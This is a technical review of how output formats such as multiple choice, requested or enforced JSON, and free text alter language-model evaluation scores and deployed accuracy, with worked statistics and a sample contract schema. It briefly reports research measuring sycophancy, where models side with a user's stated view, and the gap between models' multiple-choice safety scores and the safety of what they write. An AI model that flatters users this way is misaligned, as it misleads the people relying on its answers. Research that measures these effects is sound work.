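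Gringras noticed that when the question was split, the calls that handled the parts almost never received the answer options. The model was therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to fit the results to an option. To test whether using several calls was harmful in itself, he built another scaffold that gave the whole question to three calls and combined their answers. When the questions included options, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with this scaffold, the same number as without it. When the options were removed, the figures were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it.

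But losing the options can't fully explain the map-reduce result. On TruthfulQA, open answers scored higher than multiple choice, yet map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%. The harm more likely comes from losing the rest of the question or from having to match partial answers to an option at the end, and in either case the model is no longer answering the benchmark's intended question.

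Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, while the overall change was only 0.4 points. Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keywords, instead of with a language model judge, would have changed four of his five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

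### Opinion surveys

In opinion surveys, which have no correct answers, a change of format can alter the opinions a model appears to hold. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined a popular political quiz that asks how strongly people agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the listed answers. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models gave substantially different answers. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it worded the statement, and they changed again when the models wrote open-ended replies.

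The quiz clearly lacks a category that models would often use. It is harder to say whether forcing a choice reveals a prior. An opinion that changes with a paraphrase doesn't look like a settled view, but the tests on capitals showed that rewording can change a model's answers even on well-known facts.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raised a more basic objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave dozens of models questions from a large US Census Bureau survey and found that the answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options, so the format tested which letter a model would produce rather than what it would say about the topic. When they randomised the order to correct for this, the answers came close to random choice, whatever the model's size. A model could therefore seem to resemble a group of people just because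 that group's own answers were spread evenly over the options.

Gringras's sycophancy test, a more recent comparison, uses opinion questions in which the user has already expressed a view. Models resisted the user's view in 34% of multiple-choice answers and 53% of open ones. The most resistant model was GPT-5.2 with options and Claude Opus 4.6 without them. A natural explanation is that an open reply can discuss both sides, which a judge may count as resisting, while the multiple-choice options include no such answer and force the model to support one side. But sycophancy is also a response to the prompt, and these results don't show which opinion the models would have favoured if the user had expressed none.

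Results sometimes agree across formats. Average scores on the original triage vignettes hardly changed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the restrictions and the request for a letter. Gringras notes that *SafetyBench*, a multiple-choice safety test, reported a correlation between models' scores and the safety of what they wrote. That correlation is compatible with the gap in *Fake Alignment*, because the same models can rank highest in both formats even if every model scores lower in one. Multiple choice may be good enough for ranking models, though not for estimating how often a model will write something unsafe.

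### The case for forcing an answer

The best argument for forced choice is that a non-committal answer can hide a leaning that matters. Advice that covers every possibility may leave a patient with asthma unsure whether to go to hospital tonight. Asking for a letter shows what the model would recommend if it had to choose. The patient-style vignettes support this use, because the forced letter matched the physicians' levels more often than the judges' reading of free text did.

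The same argument can apply to opinions. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model discusses a political statement 100 times in free text, giving a balanced answer 80 times, agreeing 15 times and disagreeing 5 times. If a forced choice only removes the balanced answers, the model should agree about 75% of the time. If it did so with the options in either order and across several paraphrases, that would be good evidence of a leaning that a free-text survey could easily miss.

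If the model instead chose whichever option came first 75% of the time, it would be favouring a position in the list. If it agreed 75% of the time when forced to choose but never took a side in free text, the leaning might be real without affecting most users. The leaning would matter more if it also influenced tasks people do give models, such as summarising a political debate, but a survey can't show whether it does.

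## Choosing formats for evaluations and deployed systems

Nobody seems to have tested the same conflict questions in all the common formats. Stringli and colleagues came closest, but their multiple-choice version changed two things at once by adding options and removing the room for working. Paraselli and colleagues wrote both an open question and a four-option version for every person, building, artwork and logo in their tests, but ran only the open questions.

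### Crossing format with conflict

The missing experiment needs two versions of each question. The conflict version might be "Redefine π as 462. What is π times 3?" The neutral version uses a made-up word: "Define dax as 462. What is dax times 3?" Both require the same multiplication and have the answer 1,386, but only the π version has a competing memorised answer, about 9.42. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, also used made-up words in a sorting task, naming the categories "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava" so that the names would give no hints.

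The ordinary question, with no redefinition, can be a misleading comparison because a model may be able to recall the Earth's surface area without any working. A format that prevents working would then hurt only the conflict version, which would look like a stronger reliance on memory. The ordinary question is still useful for checking that the model has memorised the answer.

The prompt also has to specify whether the model should use its memorised answer or the information in the prompt. The word "redefine" does this for π, but a plain factual statement needs an explicit instruction, like the ones Jeripity Venkata used.

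Each version then goes through eight formats: free text, short answer, multiple choice with and without the memorised option, and JSON with the answer first or last, each either requested or enforced. Comparing them in pairs isolates one change at a time, or nearly so:

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Free text and short answer | Room for written working |
| Short answer and multiple choice without the memorised option | Visible options |
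| Multiple choice without and with the memorised option | Sight of the memorised answer |
| Free text and requested JSON with the answer last | The format request |
| Requested JSON with the answer last and first | Order of the fields |
| Requested and enforced JSON | Blocking of invalid tokens |

When the memorised option is removed, another wrong number should replace it to keep the list the same length. Removing it automatically raises accuracy somewhat, because a model that arrives at 9.42 can't choose it. The temperature, length limit and thinking setting should stay fixed throughout. Each format also needs several wordings, given how much wording mattered in the tests on capitals.

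### The difference-in-differences formula

Let M(conflict, f) be the share of conflict questions on which a model gives the memorised answer in format f, and M(neutral, f) the share of neutral questions on which it gives that same answer. The shift towards memory, compared with free text, is

shift(f) = [M(conflict, f) − M(conflict, free)] − [M(neutral, f) − M(neutral, free)]

The second bracket removes anything that would have happened without a memorised answer. For example, there is no reason to answer 9.42 to the question about dax, but a model that guesses among four options will sometimes pick it. Replacing M with accuracy gives the accuracy loss on conflict questions beyond the general loss.

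In this invented example, two formats do equal damage to accuracy on conflict questions. The figures are percentages of replies:

| Format | Version | Instructed | Memorised | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Neutral | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Free text | Conflict | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| JSON, answer first | Neutral | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| JSON, answer first | Conflict | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Multiple choice | Neutral | 85 | 5 | 10 |
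| Multiple choice | Conflict | 60 | 35 | 5 |

With JSON, accuracy falls by 20 points on both versions, so the extra loss is (60 − 80) − (70 − 90) = 0. The shift is also zero, (12 − 10) − (2 − 0) = 0. The format has made the model worse at the task without increasing its reliance on 3.14159.

With multiple choice, the extra loss is (60 − 80) − (85 − 90) = −15 points, and the shift is (35 − 10) − (5 − 0) = 20 points. Only 5 of the 20 points lost are a general loss. Without neutral questions, a study would have shown the same 20-point fall for both formats.

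The subtraction assumes that a general loss would lower both versions' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful near 0% or 100%, where scores can't change much in one direction, so questions of middling difficulty work best. A positive shift can also occur because the model can't write out its working, since a model that can't multiply can still recall an answer for π but not for dax. Including questions that need no working, such as the first digit of π, would show whether the shift persists when lost working can't explain it.

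### Pairing the answers and choosing the sample size

Because every question appears in every condition, the analysis can compare each question with itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing models, and it works equally well for formats. Each question's four scores give a difference in differences, d. Over n questions, the standard error of the average d is √(Var(d) / n). If the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, it is significant at the 5% level.

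For a simple right-or-wrong comparison of two formats, Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions whose result changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the format requests in their tests, b was about 15 and c about 11 per 100 questions. At those rates, 500 questions would give counts of 75 and 55 and a z of 1.75, which is not significant. With 1,000 questions, z would be 2.48.

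Miller's formula for the number of questions, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ, comes down to

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the per-question difference. In his example V is 1/9 and δ is 3 points, which gives 969 questions. With as many changed answers as Lee and colleagues found, V is about 0.26, and detecting a 4-point loss takes roughly 1,270.

The crossed experiment needs more questions because it subtracts one noisy difference from another. If the two differences vary independently, the variance V doubles to 0.52. Detecting a 10-point shift then takes about 410 questions, and a 5-point shift about 1,630. With the 15 questions per cell that Stringli and colleagues had, the smallest detectable shift would be around 50 points.

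When a model's answers vary between attempts, asking each question several times lets an evaluation detect smaller differences. In another of Miller's examples, going from one attempt to ten on 198 questions cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature instead, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

Repeating questions doesn't make up for a lack of variety in them. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. A thousand questions about 15 constants have the same weakness.

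Comparing seven formats with free text also gives seven chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no format had any effect, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant result. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this across every comparison, including any that a researcher might not report.

### Reasoning first and formatting second

In a deployed system, a program usually has to read the reply, so the reply has to stay structured. The easiest way to keep the format from harming the model's reasoning is to put a reasoning field before the answer field.

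Lin measured the benefit of a reasoning field by having models sort 48 short workplace messages according to whether each stated its conclusion before or after the reason. The schema defined the categories. Adding the field raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77% to 98% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 54% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 82% to 99% even with extended thinking already on, so extended thinking doesn't always replace a reasoning field.

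A fuller way to separate answering from formatting is to use two calls, one to answer in free text and one to convert the answer. In *The Format Tax*, this recovered most of the accuracy that open models lost, but Lee and colleagues say it takes roughly twice the tokens and adds the delay of a second call.

### Switching enforcement on after a trigger

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, get a similar separation from one call. Their method, In-Writing, works like this:

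1. The model writes freely, with no tokens blocked.
2. The decoder watches for a trigger token.
3. When the trigger appears, the decoder starts blocking every token that would break the schema.
4. The model fills in the JSON, with its own reasoning still in view, and stops.

The choice of trigger can greatly affect accuracy. JSON starts with an opening brace, but a model may also write a brace in the middle of a calculation. If braces are a trigger, the decoder then forces the model to answer too early. Qwen3.5-9B got 62% of GSM8K arithmetic problems right with braces as a trigger. It got 93% right with only the end marker as the trigger, so that the JSON came when the model would otherwise have stopped.

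In-Writing beat JSON enforced from the first token in most of the tests. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scored 78% with In-Writing and 49% with full enforcement. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which scored 92% and 89%.

The reasoning is identical to that in free text, so all of the gain over free text comes from extracting the answer. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K rose from 63% to 89%, but a simple search for the phrase "answer is:" had found an answer in only 71% of its free-text replies. The same search found an answer in all of Qwen3-8B's replies, and that model's score hardly changed (91.7% to 91.8%).

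The JSON adds 5 to 20 tokens and introduces a few errors. In one reply the text concluded with $52,500 but the JSON field contained 52, perhaps because the field's pattern didn't allow a comma. The right answer was 25,000, so this didn't affect the score. When a second, larger model read the same reasoning, it found a right answer that In-Writing had missed on up to 3.9% of questions, depending on the model and task. More often, In-Writing had a right answer that the larger model missed. This happened on up to 11.8% of questions in Last Letter, where the enforced pattern removed stray spaces and hyphens.

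### Drafting before constrained generation

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, also have the model write a free-text draft first, but they enforce the format in a separate second pass. In that pass, the model receives the question and the draft, and the decoder enforces the schema from the first token.

The draft helps because an opening bracket and field names become likely once the model has a finished solution in front of it, so blocking changes less. Without the draft, a model about to write "The answer is" gives the bracket very little probability, and blocking changes a lot. In one example, the equation was 3(2x − 1) = 81. Direct enforcement gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while the draft method gave the right answer, 14.

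Averaged over six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with direct enforcement to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the smallest model went from 15% to 39%, and the largest (14 billion weights) went from 86% to 95%. Some of the gain comes from the extra text. When the researchers held total tokens equal on the MATH-500 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model gained 3 points instead of 23, though the smallest model still gained 9.

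On an H100 graphics processor, the extra pass increased running time by 13% to 46% over enforcement alone. The conversion did less well, turning between 16% and 27% of correct drafts on MATH-500 into wrong final answers, depending on the model. Some of these may be notation errors, since mathematical markup uses many backslashes and JSON requires each one to be doubled.

Reddy and colleagues also disagree with Lee and colleagues about what causes the loss of accuracy. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, requesting JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues had attributed most of the loss to the request. The two groups used mostly different models and schemas, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new system.

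### Keeping the format out of the prompt

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, go further and don't tell the model about the format at all. Its prompt contains only the task. A small statistical model, trained on over a million of the larger model's replies, estimates the chance F(s) that the reply will end up in the required form if the next token is s. The decoder then picks tokens in proportion to

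p(s) × F(s)^γ

where p(s) is the larger model's own probability and γ sets how hard to steer. This is close to the correction that Özgü and colleagues made to plain blocking. If the model is about to conclude with "The total number is", the method, called DECO-G, nudges it towards the required phrase "The final answer is".

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 85%, 89% and 92% on GSM8K with DECO-G, 3 to 6 points higher than with ordinary enforcement of the same phrase. The gains were smaller on other tasks. In finding who did what in news text, Qwen2.5-7B matched words to roles slightly better with enforced JSON than with DECO-G.

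The method took 5.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.1 for plain generation and 8.1 for a common enforcement library. The small model has to be retrained for each language model, so the method is awkward for teams that change models often or can't see token probabilities.

These are the measured costs. The baselines differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another:

| Method | Added cost | Answers lost in conversion |
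|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field before the answer | The length of the reasoning | No separate conversion |
| Two calls | About twice the tokens | Accuracy fell significantly in 2 of 72 comparisons |
| Enforcement after the end marker | 5 to 20 tokens | Up to 3.9% of questions |
| Draft, then enforcement | 13% to 46% more time than enforcement alone | 16% to 27% of correct drafts |
| DECO-G | 67% more time per token than plain generation | No separate conversion |

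None of these tests used a prompt that conflicts with a memorised answer, but a formatting step is unlikely to correct a draft that already gives the memorised answer instead of following the prompt. On MATH-500, the second pass of Reddy and colleagues' method turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3% of the time.

### A schema for a contract that redefines a dozen

Suppose a bakery's supply contract (an invented one) contains these two sentences: "In this agreement, a dozen means 13 items. The supplier will deliver 20 dozen rolls every Monday." A program needs the number of rolls in each delivery. The contract's answer is 20 × 13 = 260, and the memorised meaning of a dozen gives 240. The prompt tells the model to use the contract's definitions wherever it has them, and the schema has three fields:

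```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "quote": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Exact words from the contract that settle the answer, including definitions. Empty if there are none."
    },
    "reasoning": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "How the quoted words lead to the answer."
    },
    "rolls_per_delivery": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "A whole number in digits, or: insufficient information"
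    }
  },
  "required": ["quote", "reasoning", "rolls_per_delivery"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A good reply copies both sentences and works out 20 × 13 before writing 260, so the 13 appears in the reply, close to the answer. If the contract instead defined "dozen" by reference to Annex B, and Annex B was missing, the right value would be "insufficient information". A schema that didn't allow that value would make the model more likely to answer 240.

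The answer field is a string because number fields can be risky when the format is enforced. A model that starts to write "1,040" in a whole-number field can't write the comma, and may be left with 1. Reddy and colleagues found that changing the answer field from text to a whole number lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K by 3 points. The program can check and convert the string afterwards.

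Definitions should appear in only one place. Lin gave models correct category definitions in the prompt and wrong ones in the schema's descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52% to 7%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, while GPT-5.4's did not fall. A leftover schema description such as "number of rolls (1 dozen = 12)" could therefore override the contract even in a model that would otherwise follow it.

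Of the three choices in this schema, only putting the reasoning before the answer has good experimental support, and that support is for accuracy on tasks without a memorised answer. Lin's categories had made-up names, so memory of the names couldn't interfere.

The main reason to ask for a quotation is that a program can check it. Researchers have measured how often models fail to give their sources, but that doesn't show whether asking for sources improves the answers. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025), 10.8% of the orders a model extracted from doctor-patient conversations lacked the required pointer to the source, and 11 descriptions contained text that wasn't in the transcript. An exact text search would catch an invented quotation, but not a reply that quotes "20 dozen rolls every Monday", leaves out the definition and answers 240.

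Tests of abstention support an "insufficient information" value for factual questions, but they didn't use this kind of schema. For extraction, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) scores hallucination, where the model supplies a value that the document doesn't contain, separately from omission, where it leaves out one that the document does contain. The bakery would want a third count, for answers of 240.

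Nobody appears to have tested the three choices together on documents that contradict common knowledge. A team could do so on a small scale by writing a second set of contracts in which "a crate means 13 items" and the supplier delivers 20 crates. If the model answers correctly for crates but not for dozens, the errors come from its memory of what a dozen is.

The schema also doesn't scale well. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill in 369 fields from company financial reports, and none produced a valid reply. Long outputs caused more trouble than long documents. Adding a quotation and a reasoning field to each of 369 values would make the output several times longer, so it would be safer to split the job into smaller requests or include the extra fields only for values where a mistake would be serious.

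### When a constrained format is the better choice

A constrained format is a sensible default when the answer comes from a short, complete list and needs little reasoning. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, models chose among 49 diseases. Gemma2-9B got 53% right with JSON enforced throughout, 50% with In-Writing, and 23% when a second model extracted the answer from free text. The second model sometimes added a phrase before the disease name, which made a correct answer unreadable.

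Structure can also help a weak model organise its work. Qwen3.5-2B tracked swapped objects better with enforced JSON that included a reasoning field (62%) than with In-Writing (51%). For several recent closed models, requesting JSON reduces accuracy so little that a second call would be hard to justify.

Enforcing a schema makes most sense when it allows every answer that could be right, including "insufficient information", and when a broken reply is about as bad as a wrong one. If a wrong value would do more harm than a failed request, it may be better to leave the format unenforced, check each reply and ask again if it is invalid.

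### Testing the format that users will get

An evaluation meant to predict how a system will behave should use that system's output format, including the software that enforces it. Lee and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 nano for XML lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 3 points, while enforcing the XML lowered it by 59. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same prompt and enforcement. A team that tested the newer model in free text, or in XML without enforcement, would have had no reason to expect such a drop.

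The match between evaluation and deployment has to include the thinking setting, the length limit and the kind of message users send. A health chatbot should be tested on conversations in patients' own words, with judges who can record "go today" or "go if it gets worse". If software reads one JSON field, the evaluation should score that field as the software will read it.

Running the same questions in free text is a useful comparison. If the model answers 260 in free text and 240 in the JSON field, the developer can change the schema. If it answers 240 in both, a new schema may not be enough, and the prompt or the model probably needs to change.
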